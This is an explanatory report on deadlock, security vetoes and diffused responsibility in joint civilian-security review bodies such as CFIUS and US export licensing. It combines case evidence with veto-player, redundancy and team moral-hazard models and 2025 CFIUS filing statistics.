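# Deadlock, Security Vetoes and Diffused Responsibility in Joint Civilian and Security Review Bodies

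## What are joint civilian and security review bodies, and what is said to go wrong in them?

A hybrid review body is a standing arrangement in which civilian and security agencies must jointly decide, or advise on, individual cases, such as the sale of a company to a foreign buyer or the export of a sensitive machine. One of the oldest is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of US departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risk. *Defense Trade* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes a dispute among CFIUS members in the early 2000s over a proposed foreign acquisition. The Defense Department worried about its supply of specialised integrated circuits, which are used in drones, military radios and encryption devices. The Treasury and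 several other members considered this a matter of industrial policy, not security. Defense and the Department of Homeland Security were drawing up an agreement with the companies, but the other members would not let it mention the committee, so a clause with strong enforcement language was removed. GAO's auditors thought this made the consequences of breaking the agreement less certain.

Governments share these decisions because no single department has all the knowledge they require. Civilian agencies know what a deal is worth, who else could supply the product, and how investors will react to a refusal. Security agencies hold classified information about the buyer, and they answer for the damage if a threat turns out to be real. Each side can also check the other's bias, since a department that promotes investment tends to see few threats, and one that guards secrets gains little when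 a deal goes well.

Governments may also set up these bodies for political reasons. President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in 1975, when Americans worried that oil-exporting countries would use their new wealth to buy American assets. In *Modernizing CFIUS*, Tarbert (2021), a former Treasury official, writes that the committee in effect headed off a law that would have discriminated against those countries.

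At first CFIUS could do little more than monitor foreign investment. In 1988 the Exon-Florio amendment let the president block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Presidents have since prohibited 11 deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The committee clears deals far more often, sometimes with a mitigation agreement, in which a company accepts binding security conditions in return for approval.

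Export licensing covers goods and technology instead of companies. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application and recommend a decision. Commerce also has the job of promoting American trade, which the licensing process restricts.

The Atomic Energy Act divides the review of nuclear exports differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel, but only after the State Department has notified it that the executive branch judges the export will not harm the common defence and security. The Energy Department authorises transfers of nuclear know-how, but it needs the State Department's agreement and must consult Defense, Commerce and the Commission.

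### Four features of design

Two bodies with nearly the same members can behave very differently, and much of the difference comes from their rules, such as who votes and who only advises. CFIUS has nine voting members, including the Treasury, Defense and Justice departments and the US Trade Representative. The Director of National Intelligence provides a threat analysis for the committee's reviews but has no vote.

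Review bodies also differ in their decision rules. Some need consensus, some need only a majority, and in others the chair decides, subject to appeal. Export licensing disputes follow the third rule. The chair of the Operating Committee considers the agencies' recommendations and then decides, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page. A majority of agencies can add a company to Commerce's Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, but all of them must agree to remove one.

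CFIUS is harder to classify. An older version of its governing order, kept by the National Archives, required the chair to send the president the members' differing views whenever they could not make a unanimous recommendation. The White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858 Concerning Foreign Investment* (2008) drops the word "unanimous" from that provision and sends the case to the president when the committee cannot reach a decision. The same order lets any one member force a full investigation by telling the chair that a deal threatens national security and that nothing has yet removed the threat. A security veto is the formal or practical power of a security objection to stop a decision that other agencies support. The CFIUS version is limited because a lone objector can stop quick clearance but not the deal itself.

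Escalation means sending a disputed case to more senior officials, and eventually to the president. An agency that loses before the Operating Committee has five days to appeal to the chair of the next body up, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, or the ruling becomes final. In CFIUS, the next step is the president, who has 15 days to act. An objection carries less weight than the formal rules suggest if nobody is willing to escalate it, and a mid-level official may well hesitate to ask a cabinet secretary to take a dispute to the president.

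The remaining feature, the default outcome, is what happens if the agencies decide nothing. With an export licence the default is refusal, since the goods cannot leave without one. With CFIUS it is roughly the reverse. The deal stands unless the president acts, though the government may review it years later if the buyer never obtained clearance. Deadlock occurs when the agencies fail to reach a decision under the rule and deadline that bind them. Whoever prefers the default can then win by waiting, and formal models of shared veto power make this result precise.

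Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has benefited from this kind of deadlock. It owns all of Riot Games, controls Supercell and has 28% of Epic Games, and CFIUS has spent years reviewing whether those stakes endanger American players' personal data. *Trump administration reportedly reviews whether Tencent can retain stakes* (2026), a TechNode article relaying Reuters reporting, says that during the Biden administration the Justice Department leaned towards making Tencent sell some or all of them, while the Treasury preferred safeguards such as keeping the data separate. The administration ended without a final decision, as the business site PYMNTS also reported, and Tencent still had its shares in March 2026. If the default had been divestment, the same disagreement would have given the Justice Department what it wanted.

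### Three charges, and what would count as evidence

Critics accuse hybrid review bodies of weak compromises, disguised motives and failures for which no one is responsible. Each accusation is easy to make after the fact, because ordinary and even sensible behaviour can leave the same evidence.

A lowest-common-denominator decision is one chosen because every agency can tolerate it, though most would prefer another. If joint bodies were prone to such decisions, the agencies' opening positions would usually lie on either side of the result, and few agencies would have asked for it. Cases would end in conditions or postponement more often than the risks warranted, and the conditions would be poorly matched to the stated danger. But a middle course is sometimes right. If the only danger in a deal is the buyer's access to customer data, a rule that blocks that access is better than either a ban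 or unconditional approval, and a careful official working alone would also choose it.

Some testimony supports the charge. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, report a consensus among lawyers who practise before the committee, shared by many officials, that it increasingly imposes conditions as a hedge against domestic political risk. They say officials fear criticism for approving any deal with even a remote link to China, but the older norm of open investment makes them reluctant to block deals. Officials therefore impose conditions, which often do little for security. Heifetz is a CFIUS lawyer and the paper argues for lighter regulation, so its account deserves somewhat less weight. The fear of blame it describes would also affect a single agency about as much as it affects nine.

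Members of a review body can disagree even when its recorded decisions are unanimous. The Treasury told GAO in 2005 that the committee had always reached consensus, but GAO's interviews and case files showed that members disagreed about what counts as a threat, how much time a review needs and when to open an investigation. In one such case, the company withdrew its filing and no investigation followed, so the narrower view of national security prevailed without a vote.

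One suspicion is that security claims are pretextual, meaning that the stated security reason is not the real ground for the decision. CFIUS invites this suspicion because it may act only on national security grounds, so an agency with a trade or political aim has to put that aim in security terms. If a claim were pretextual, the security objections would probably come from agencies with no security brief, while the defence establishment was unconcerned. CNN (2025) reported something like this over U.S. Steel, whose sale the US Trade Representative opposed on security grounds while the heads of the Treasury and Defense were against blocking it. A pretextual objection would probably also fade once the buyer made an economic concession, and would not be raised against other buyers who posed the same risk.

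Agencies acting honestly can produce much of this pattern. Their best evidence may be classified, which leaves them with only a thin reason to give in public. Economic capacity can also be a security matter itself, and the statute lists domestic production needed for defence among the factors CFIUS may weigh. That makes the Treasury's answer in the integrated-circuits case less convincing. The Treasury also had its own interest, since the office that staffed the committee was responsible for promoting open investment. An agency can serve its own aims by calling another department's worry "industrial policy", just as it can by raising a false alarm. Disputes also do not always divide civilian agencies from security agencies. In a 2001 case about precision optics, Commerce joined Defense in raising concerns that Treasury officials dismissed.

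*A New CFIUS* (2022), a law review essay, argues that the committee's multi-member structure leaves it open to interference by a president with protectionist motives. It recommends an independent agency whose members the president could not remove at will. This remedy suggests that the problem is the president's power over the members. If so, a single cabinet department would have the same problem.

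Diffused responsibility means that so many agencies share a decision that none of them can be held to account for its result. The signs would be agencies that blame each other after a failure, and tasks that no agency owns. GAO found a case that fits this description almost exactly. A company bought an internet backbone business, notified CFIUS more than six months later, and then withdrew the filing with permission because the committee was busy with a more prominent deal. More than two years later, the committee had not asked the company to refile, although analysts in one agency had concerns. A Treasury official told GAO that that agency was responsible for getting the company to refile, but the committee's own guidance made the Treasury responsible for managing withdrawn cases.

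The standard remedy is a lead agency, which runs a case or monitors its conditions for the others. The 2008 White House order provides for one, and when the Treasury designates an agency to monitor conditions, it must consider whether that agency thinks it has the resources. The workload is large, with CFIUS monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

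Overwork accounts for part of the lapse that GAO found, and a single overworked office also loses track of files. Secrecy can also keep outsiders from seeing who is responsible for a decision, even when insiders know. McCusker (2026), in a law journal article, argues that CFIUS lacks accountability measures and that court challenges are ineffective. This criticism is about how little outsiders can do to hold the committee to account, and it could apply equally to a single department that made every decision in secret.

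Even when agencies share a decision, the blame can fall on one of them. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce since the autumn of 2025 to act against Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of illegally diverting American chips to China. Several agencies decide together on additions to the Entity List, but the frustrated officials complained to Commerce because it leads the committee that makes them. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Commerce denies that the confrontation took place. If the account is broadly right, the failure was that Commerce would not act, and officials knew it was responsible.

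### What to compare them with

A fair test compares a hybrid review body with a single agency deciding alone, which would have its own blind spots, friends and workload. A committee is easy to fault when compared with an ideal official who has all the intelligence, understands the industry and has no stake in the outcome, but no government has such a person to appoint.

In the integrated-circuits case, the Treasury alone, on the views it expressed, would have found no national security concern and presumably asked for no conditions. Defense alone would presumably have kept its enforcement clause, and in other cases it might have demanded conditions against very slight risks, since lost investment does not come out of its budget. The committee reached an agreement with weakened enforcement, which was less than Defense wanted but more than the Treasury thought necessary. Whether joint review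 failed here depends on which department would otherwise have decided the case and on whether the danger to the chip supply was real.

The test has to count both harmful deals that go through and harmless deals that don't, along with the time each decision takes. It also has to allow for the consultation that happens without a committee, since a lone agency still needs other departments' intelligence and still hears their objections, though informally and with no rule for settling them. The comparison is difficult because CFIUS keeps its cases confidential and the same kind of decision rarely comes before both a committee and a single department.

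## What does theory predict when several agencies must agree?

Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot count CFIUS's mistakes, but they can still predict which mistakes a set of rules would produce. Political scientists and economists have done much of this work while studying shared decisions in coalition governments, the European Community, teams of workers and guard forces at nuclear plants. Few of them were thinking about takeovers or export licences, so their results need some adjusting.

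### More vetoes, fewer options

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement a policy change requires. A veto player accepts a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the status quo, and the "winset" is the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because any proposal that six players accept would also pass if only five of them had to agree. Tsebelis also shows that the winset never grows when one player moves further from another along the same line. A small winset allows only small changes, and the players may not bother with those if negotiating takes too much effort.

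Suppose conditions on a foreign takeover are scored from 0, approval with no conditions, to 10, a ban. The Treasury wants light conditions, at 2, and Defense wants heavy ones, at 8. Each prefers whatever is closer to its own position. If they cannot agree, the deal goes through without conditions, at 0. The Treasury will accept conditions up to 4, which is as far from its ideal as 0 is. Defense prefers anything else on the scale to 0, so the two can agree on conditions between 0 and 4. If Commerce also has a veto and wants very light conditions, at 1, the three can agree on nothing stricter than 2.

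If the same three agencies face a default of 10, as they would with an export that cannot leave without a licence, Defense will accept nothing below 6, while the other two prefer any other outcome on the scale to a refusal. They now settle between 6 and 10, although their preferences have not changed. Every agency has a veto in both situations, but the agency whose preference is closest to the default has most of the power.

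Tsebelis says that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". He takes no general view on whether stability is desirable. People who like the default will want a system that rarely departs from it. But when the default does harm, a government needs to be able to decide quickly.

The agency that writes the proposal also has an advantage. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose its favourite among the outcomes that the others would accept. With two agencies and a default of 0, the Treasury would propose 2 and Defense would propose 4. Once Commerce also has a veto, both would propose 2, so it no longer matters which of them writes the proposal. A lead agency that drafts a mitigation agreement should therefore have the most influence when few others can reject the draft.

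These models treat each player's preferences as fixed, which suits party politics better than a review of evidence. If a classified report persuaded the Treasury to move from 2 to 6, the Treasury and Defense could agree on anything above the default. Departments also disagree internally. Tsebelis finds that a group deciding by majority can accept changes that a single person in the same position would reject, especially when its members are divided. Commerce, with its conflicting responsibilities for trade, might therefore be easier to bargain with than a department with one purpose, unless its secretary imposes a single position.

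### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why European integration had stalled without collapsing. He had found a similar pattern in West Germany, where the federal and state governments jointly planned university construction, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation. In both places, central decisions required the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of the member governments.

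Scharpf argues that unanimity protects every party from being made worse off when they face a single decision and can go their own way if talks fail. In a permanent arrangement that nobody can easily leave, failure to agree keeps the old policy in force. The policy fits its circumstances less and less well, but it survives as long as one member prefers it to the proposed change. Scharpf's main example was the Common Agricultural Policy. High guaranteed prices produced huge surpluses, which Europeans paid for in the shops and through their taxes, and many small farmers still had inadequate incomes. The member governments could not agree on a thorough reform, and they had given up much of their power to act separately.

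The trap applies only loosely to takeover reviews, because each deal starts a new one. It applies better to standing decisions. An Entity List entry, for example, can stay in place after the original reasons for it no longer hold if one agency refuses to remove it.

Scharpf also noticed that unanimity tends to develop where no rule requires it. A small group of cautious governments negotiating rules that will bind them all may prefer not to outvote one another, even when a majority could win a particular vote. Members of a review body may likewise have vetoes in practice that its formal rules do not give them.

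The outcome depends heavily on how the members negotiate. In what Scharpf calls problem-solving, they pursue a common goal and keep it separate from how the burden is shared. In bargaining, each member considers only whether it gains more from agreeing than from failing to agree. Bargainers trade favours across issues, so a member may hold up one decision to win something in another. Within CFIUS, this gives agencies a motive to make security claims as a pretext.

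Trading favours works only if the winners can compensate the losers. Scharpf expects it to fail when losses are hard to quantify, when nobody knows how large they will be, or when there is no overall gain to share. Security disputes often have at least two of these features. For example, it is hard to say how much foreign investment would make up for a compromised chip supply. Officials who cannot trade may settle for a lowest-common-denominator decision that leaves each department's responsibilities unchanged.

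Requiring agreement does not always produce deadlock. European governments later passed more social legislation than their decision rules would have suggested, partly under pressure from court rulings. American agencies also often cooperate without being required to, and *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, an article on policymaking between agencies, reports that most of this policymaking is voluntary. An agency can leave a voluntary arrangement that stops working, but the Defense Department cannot leave CFIUS.

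### What an appeal to the president changes

The governments of the European Community had no common superior to settle their disputes, whereas American departments have the president. An agency that can appeal to the president will compare a proposed compromise with what it expects to get from the appeal, allowing for the trouble of appealing.

In the takeover example, the default is 0, the Treasury wants 2 and Defense wants 8. Suppose both expect the president to choose 6, and each would lose time and goodwill worth one point by escalating. Defense will then refuse anything below 5, and the Treasury will go as high as 7, so they can settle anywhere from 5 to 7 without involving the president. If neither could appeal, Defense could get no more than 4.

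The threat has to be believable. If Defense would lose five points by escalating, perhaps because its secretary has other disputes to win that week, it would accept any conditions above 1. If it would lose more than six points, it would rather let the deal through than escalate. The Treasury could then ignore the threat, and the range of possible agreements would return to 0 to 4.

Cases should reach the president mainly when the agencies disagree about what the president would decide. If Defense expects the president to choose 8, the Treasury expects 2, and each would concede one point to avoid an appeal, Defense will accept nothing below 7 and the Treasury nothing above 3, so they cannot settle. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that agencies seldom disagree, because agencies that correctly predict the president's decision may fight hard over a compromise and still settle.

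The possibility of escalation also lets the president's aims influence cases that the president never sees. If the agencies expect the president to decide based on tariffs or an election, they will bargain towards that decision. But a president who stays out may leave nobody in charge. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can make it unclear who is accountable and insulate the agencies from the president. Shah recommends presidential oversight or, preferably, involvement from the start.

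### What a second opinion is worth

This section has so far treated each extra agency as an obstacle, but it may also notice something the others missed. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against the usual charge that it is wasteful. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his claim that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), also from Acquisition Talk, includes a passage in which Landau says that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors.

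Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's idea, gave the example, retold by the investing site Farnam Street, of a car with two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop the car. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred.

A review body can err by blocking a harmless case as well as by approving a dangerous one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both errors. Adding an agency that can block makes the body less likely to approve a dangerous case but more likely to block a harmless one.

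Suppose five agencies review every case. Each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless cases and misses 40% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any one agency can block a case, a case passes only if none of the five objects. The body then stops 22.6% of harmless cases (1 − 0.95^5) and passes about 1% of dangerous ones (0.4^5). If it takes three objections to block a case, the body stops only about 0.1% of harmless cases but passes about 32% of dangerous ones.

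The table's last two columns show results for a body whose members sometimes rely on the same intelligence. They assume that in half of all cases every agency adopts one shared assessment, which has the same error rates as a single agency's.

| Objections needed to block | Harmless cases stopped, independent | Dangerous cases passed, independent | Harmless cases stopped, half shared | Dangerous cases passed, half shared |
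|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency deciding alone | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 8.7% | 3.6% | 24.4% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 35.9% |
| All five | Almost none | 92.2% | 2.5% | 66.1% |

Officials might describe both the "any one" rule and the "all five" rule as consensus, so the term means little unless the reader also knows what happens to a case when the agencies disagree. Each agency has a veto if all must agree to approve a case, but almost every dangerous case gets through if all must agree to block it.

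If agencies make mistakes independently, a rule that requires two objections passes fewer dangerous cases and stops fewer harmless ones than a lone agency would. If 20 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous, requiring one objection instead of two would stop about 200 more harmless cases and catch between one and two more dangerous ones. That is worth doing only if passing a dangerous case does at least about 130 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, which could be true of a nuclear export but seems unlikely for a typical property purchase.

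The weakest assumption here is that the agencies judge independently. If the intelligence director's threat analysis overlooks a buyer's ties to a foreign army, most CFIUS members will probably overlook them too. When the agencies rely on one assessment in every case, all five rules have the same error rates as a single agency, 5% and 40%. Even if they rely on a shared assessment in only one case in ten, the share of dangerous cases that get past the "any one" rule rises from 1% to about 5%.

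Agencies can also differ so much that they do not back each other up. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) distinguishes redundancy from "shared regulatory space", a broader category in which agencies may have related but different responsibilities. Suppose that only Defense can recognise a particular danger and does so 60% of the time, while the other four agencies object at their usual false-alarm rate of 5%. A three-of-five rule would pass about 99% of such cases, because the other agencies would outvote Defense. If any one agency could block, about 33% would pass. Specialist knowledge is therefore a better argument for a security veto than the number of agencies involved.

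Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, a legal study of financial regulation, similarly distinguishes "either-or" enforcement, where either of two agencies can act, from "mother-may-I" schemes, where one must ask the other's permission. Only the either-or arrangement provides a backup when the danger comes from failing to act, because one agency can make up for the other's inaction. In a mother-may-I scheme, inaction by either agency can stop them both.

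Merging the agencies into a single large department would not end these conflicts. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies or abolishing functions will not solve the problems of overlapping authority, and they recommend tools such as formal agreements and joint policymaking. Biber (2012) replies that governments will always have to choose how far to combine or divide decisions. People in a merged department would still disagree about a takeover, though their secretary could settle the matter without going to the president.

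### Shared blame and effort

The error rates above also depend on each agency working equally hard whether it reviews alone or with others. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) gives a reason to doubt this. If several people produce something together and an outsider can see only the result, each has an incentive to let the others do the work.

In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the model, Border writes x for the team's output and s_i(x) for member i's share, with the shares adding up to x. The team does best when each member works up to the point where the burden of a little more effort equals what that effort adds to x. But a self-interested member counts only the part of that addition that it keeps. Every member would choose the best level only if each kept the whole of every extra unit, which is impossible when the shares add up to x.

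The loss can be large. Suppose output is the sum of five members' efforts, they divide it equally, and an effort of a costs the member a²/2. The team does best if each member chooses an effort of 1, but each will choose only 1/5. The team then gets 36% of the possible net benefit.

Blame can have the same effect if the agencies expect to divide a fixed amount of it. Suppose the agency responsible for a security failure would lose 100 points of reputation, and carrying out a check that would prevent the failure is as burdensome as losing 30. An agency deciding alone would carry out the check, but if five agencies each expected to lose only 20 points, none of them would.

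Holmstrom's remedy is a principal outside the team who can set rewards and penalties that need not add up to the team's gain or loss. For a review body, that could be a president or a congressional committee. Political blame does not have to total 100 points, and if each of the five agencies expected to lose 100, each would have reason to check. But this would be harsh on agencies that had done their jobs, and it might lead all five to run the same check. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines the narrower remedy of declaring one person responsible. Appointing a lead agency follows similar logic.

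Even with full access to the files, it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for the result of a government decision, because so many officials contribute to the decision in so many ways. Thompson, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions. In a "responsibility void", people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is "fragmented", people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

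Suppose one agency clears a buyer, another writes weak conditions and a third fails to inspect the factory. Responsibility is fragmented, but an investigator could still criticise each agency for its own part. A responsibility void, in which no agency is at fault, would require something more unusual, such as every agency acting reasonably on what the others had told it. Real failures for which no agency seems responsible may turn out to be mostly cases of fragmented responsibility, or cases in which the responsible agency denied it.

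The political scientist Scott Sagan raised similar doubts about adding guards to protect dangerous sites. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists three ways Sagan thought extra security forces could reduce security. One fault can defeat every guard at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards can shirk because they expect others to be watching. People who trust their backups can also take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

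Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that Sagan's arguments call for careful thought but says they don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. In the model in Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), a political superior decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a superior whose aims differ from theirs. If one agency already shares the superior's aims, extra agencies help less, and several can do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

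In the five-agency example, a careful agency misses 40% of dangerous cases. If any one agency can block, shirking makes the five together worse than one careful agency only when each misses more than 83%, so Bunn's optimism looks justified under that rule. If three must object, much less shirking is enough. When each agency misses 45%, the group passes about 41% of dangerous cases, slightly more than one careful agency working alone.

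Agencies may also put their effort into the wrong tasks. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency whose overseer can veto new regulations but can observe only some of the agency's work. The overseer can improve the quality of regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can observe and too little into the rest. In a joint review, a lead agency in this position might produce a long legal agreement and neglect the less visible work of checking whether the company could evade it.

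### Blame for one kind of mistake

Officials usually face more blame for approving a harmful deal than for blocking a harmless one. A security failure has a known date and victim and often leads to a congressional hearing, and investigators can identify who signed the approval. When an agency blocks a harmless deal, nobody learns that it was harmless, and the workers the buyer would have hired don't know they have reason to complain.

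This changes when an official will object. Let p be the probability that a deal is dangerous. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will object when p times the blame for a security failure is greater than (1 − p) times the blame for stopping a harmless deal. If a dangerous deal would do the country ten times as much harm as losing a harmless one, it is right to object when p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if the official would get a hundred times as much blame for a security failure as for stopping a harmless deal, they will object when p is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The official will therefore object to deals with a risk between about 1% and 9%, even though those deals are worth approving.

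If every agency has a veto, the most frightened official sets the standard for all of them. The same fear could explain the hedging conditions that CFIUS lawyers describe.

Caution is sometimes correct, because a rare failure may do so much damage that a 1% risk is too high. Fear of blame would then push officials toward the right decision. The imbalance in blame is also weaker when the party harmed by a refusal is easy to identify. A large American exporter can measure its lost sales and take the figures to Congress or the White House. Commerce may then fear blame for refusing the shipment while Defense fears blame for allowing it, so the two departments could disagree even if they believed the same intelligence.

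Officials put in less effort when they share the blame for mistakes, and they object more often when a bad approval would bring them more blame than a bad refusal. Both can happen at once because an objection takes little effort and leaves a record, while a proper investigation takes a lot of work and may find nothing. A body under both pressures would raise many objections based on little evidence.

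### What the cases can test

If the veto-player account is right, the default outcome when agencies can't agree should matter more than which agencies are members. Disputes over takeovers should then tend to end in approval with modest conditions, while comparable disputes over exports should tend to end in refusal or delay. If agencies reached similar results under opposite defaults, persuasion would probably matter more than bargaining power.

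If agencies can escalate disputes to the president, their decisions should move towards the president's views, even in cases that never reach the president. A new president with different priorities should therefore change outcomes even if the membership, the law and the intelligence stay the same. Agencies should escalate most often when they cannot guess what the president wants, and less often once a few decisions have made it clear.

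The record of a failure can help investigators tell bad rules from bad information. If one agency objected and the others overruled it, the decision rule is probably at fault. If every agency relied on the same mistaken assessment and approved, a stronger veto would not have helped. If no agency examined the risk, investigators should ask whether any agency was assigned to do so. Free-riding should be worst in tasks that no agency is responsible for and few outsiders see, such as monitoring compliance with a deal's conditions years later.

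If agencies are blamed more for security failures than for lost investment, they should object more often and set tougher conditions after a publicised security failure, without relaxing as much after a publicised loss of investment. Single agencies fear blame too, so evidence against joint review would have to come from problems created by sharing the decision, such as a compromise that none of the agencies wanted or a check that each agency left to another.

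## How often does CFIUS deadlock, and what happened when it split over U.S. Steel?

CFIUS is a good test of these predictions because it publishes annual case figures and because its dispute over the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company became unusually public.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets the timetable. A company that wants clearance can send CFIUS either a full notice or a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and the Director of National Intelligence has the first 30 days to produce a threat analysis. If the review leaves a security concern unresolved, the committee must investigate, which can take another 45 days. In extraordinary circumstances, the chair can add 15 days at the request of the lead agency's head. The president then has 15 days to announce a decision. The full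 process should therefore take at most 105 days, or 120 with the extension. The committee can suspend a pending deal in the meantime, so companies cannot rely on closing the sale to avoid a slow review.

### What the law requires when members disagree

The Code sets no number of votes for clearing a deal. A member who concludes that a deal poses an unresolved security concern must recommend suspending it, referring it to the president or imposing conditions, and must help analyze the risk. If the committee cannot reach consensus on that recommendation, the members who prefer another course must justify it in writing. The Treasury Department regulation *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* then requires the chair to set out the differing views for the president. *Executive Order 11858* also sends a case to the president if the committee recommends a ban or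 asks for a decision.

Clearing a deal requires stronger agreement. The chair and the head of the lead agency, or senior officials acting for them, must certify to Congress that in the committee's judgement no security concern remains unresolved. They could hardly sign that while another member insisted in writing that a concern remained. A lone objector who holds out to the end can therefore probably force the committee to send the deal to the president for a decision.

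Once the committee has cleared a deal, neither it nor the president can normally reopen the case unless a company gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. A united committee can therefore settle a case even if the president would have preferred another answer, while a split leaves the decision to the president.

The executive order also requires an agency that wants conditions to first give the committee a written statement of the risk and of the measures it thinks reasonably necessary. The lead agency can negotiate with the companies only after the committee has approved those measures.

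### What happened to the notices filed in 2025

Companies filed 207 notices in 2025 and CFIUS investigated 114 of them, according to CFIUS's annual report to Congress. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

| Result | Notices |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Abandoned because of security concerns or proposed conditions | 7 |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
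| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |
| All others, nearly all cleared without an agreement | 129 |

CFIUS also reports a total of 25 notices with conditions, 10 more than the table shows. In those 10, either the companies were abandoning the deal or the conditions were temporary measures while the case was still open.

A deal that companies withdraw and refile counts as two notices. Companies refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within the year, which leaves about 170 separate deals. They refiled another 14 in 2026, so roughly 156 deals finished. CFIUS cleared about one in ten of these with a mitigation agreement, which suggests that it does not impose conditions out of habit. In the difficult cases, however, conditions were the most common outcome. Security concerns decided the outcome of 24 notices, 15 of which ended in a mitigation agreement.

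The president made nine decisions on the 2,263 notices that companies filed between 2016 and 2025, or about one for every 250. Some of these cases probably reached the president because the whole committee wanted a ban, and the published figures do not separate those from splits. Formal deadlock is therefore very rare, but its exact rate is not public.

In 2025, CFIUS cases that closed in investigation took a median of 91 days and an average of 82.8. These figures cover both the initial 45-day review and the investigation that follows, which also has a legal limit of 45 days. The limit for the two stages together is 90 days, or slightly more when the last day falls on a weekend or holiday, so at least half of these cases used all or nearly all of the time allowed.

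Companies often waited longer than the figures show. CFIUS leaves out days when a lapse in government funding stopped the clock, and there were more than 120 of these between October 2025 and April 2026. A company that filed in late November could have lost about 80 days to the two lapses in 2026. The clock also restarts when a company refiles, so a deal that needs two full rounds can take six months without either notice running past its deadline.

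### Why few referrals do not prove agreement

Companies have good reasons to withdraw before a case reaches the president, because a presidential decision is public and a ban is hard to undo. For each presidential decision between 2016 and 2025, companies withdrew about 60 notices during investigations. A company needs the committee's permission to withdraw, so each withdrawal also suits the committee or is at least acceptable to it. If the agencies still disagree on day 85 and the company withdraws and refiles, they get another 90 days and avoid having to tell the president that they cannot agree.

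But most refilings probably reflect disagreement between the government and the companies, not between agencies. CFIUS says that in most cases the companies withdrew after learning that their deal posed a security risk, because they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Under the executive order, the committee must already have approved those terms.

The agencies may still have caused the delay. If they take 80 days to agree on terms, the companies have ten days left to read them, and the withdrawal looks like the companies' choice. Heifetz and Grotto recommend publishing annual figures on when the first draft of the conditions circulated among the member agencies and when in a case the companies first heard of a concern. A long gap between those dates would suggest slow bargaining inside the government.

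They also attribute the delays to officials' incentives, which have little to do with disagreement. The lawyers they consulted complained of duplicate questions that used up the 90 days. Officials gain by asking searching questions, which show that they take even remote risks seriously, but nobody gains much by stopping. This resembles the problem of visible effort in the theory of shared work, because officials can show a superior a long list of questions more easily than a sound judgement.

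### Do conditions pile up?

One version of the compromise charge is that each agency adds its favourite condition and accepts everyone else's. The conditions CFIUS imposed in 2025 are consistent with this. They included separate computer networks, limits on who could see technical information, government-approved security officers, guaranteed supplies for the government and advance notice of visits by foreigners. These conditions address different risks, which concern different agencies. Seven agencies signed at least one of the 15 agreements that accompanied clearance.

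The committee's rules make conditions less likely to pile up. The committee must approve conditions before the companies see them, so members can strike out one another's proposals. They did so in the integrated-circuits case that GAO described, where the final agreement was weaker than Defense wanted. The bargaining model also predicts light conditions when a deal goes through by default, because the agency that wants the fewest has the strongest position. Conditions would pile up only if the agencies traded favours, or if objecting to a colleague's clause was more trouble than it was worth. Both are plausible, because the companies, not the agencies, pay for most conditions.

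The total does not seem to be growing quickly either. In 2025 CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions and adopted about 26, several of them temporary. The law requires the chair and the lead agency to review old conditions periodically and end those no longer needed to address a threat. Agencies still have to monitor every agreement in force, and they made 40 site visits in 2025.

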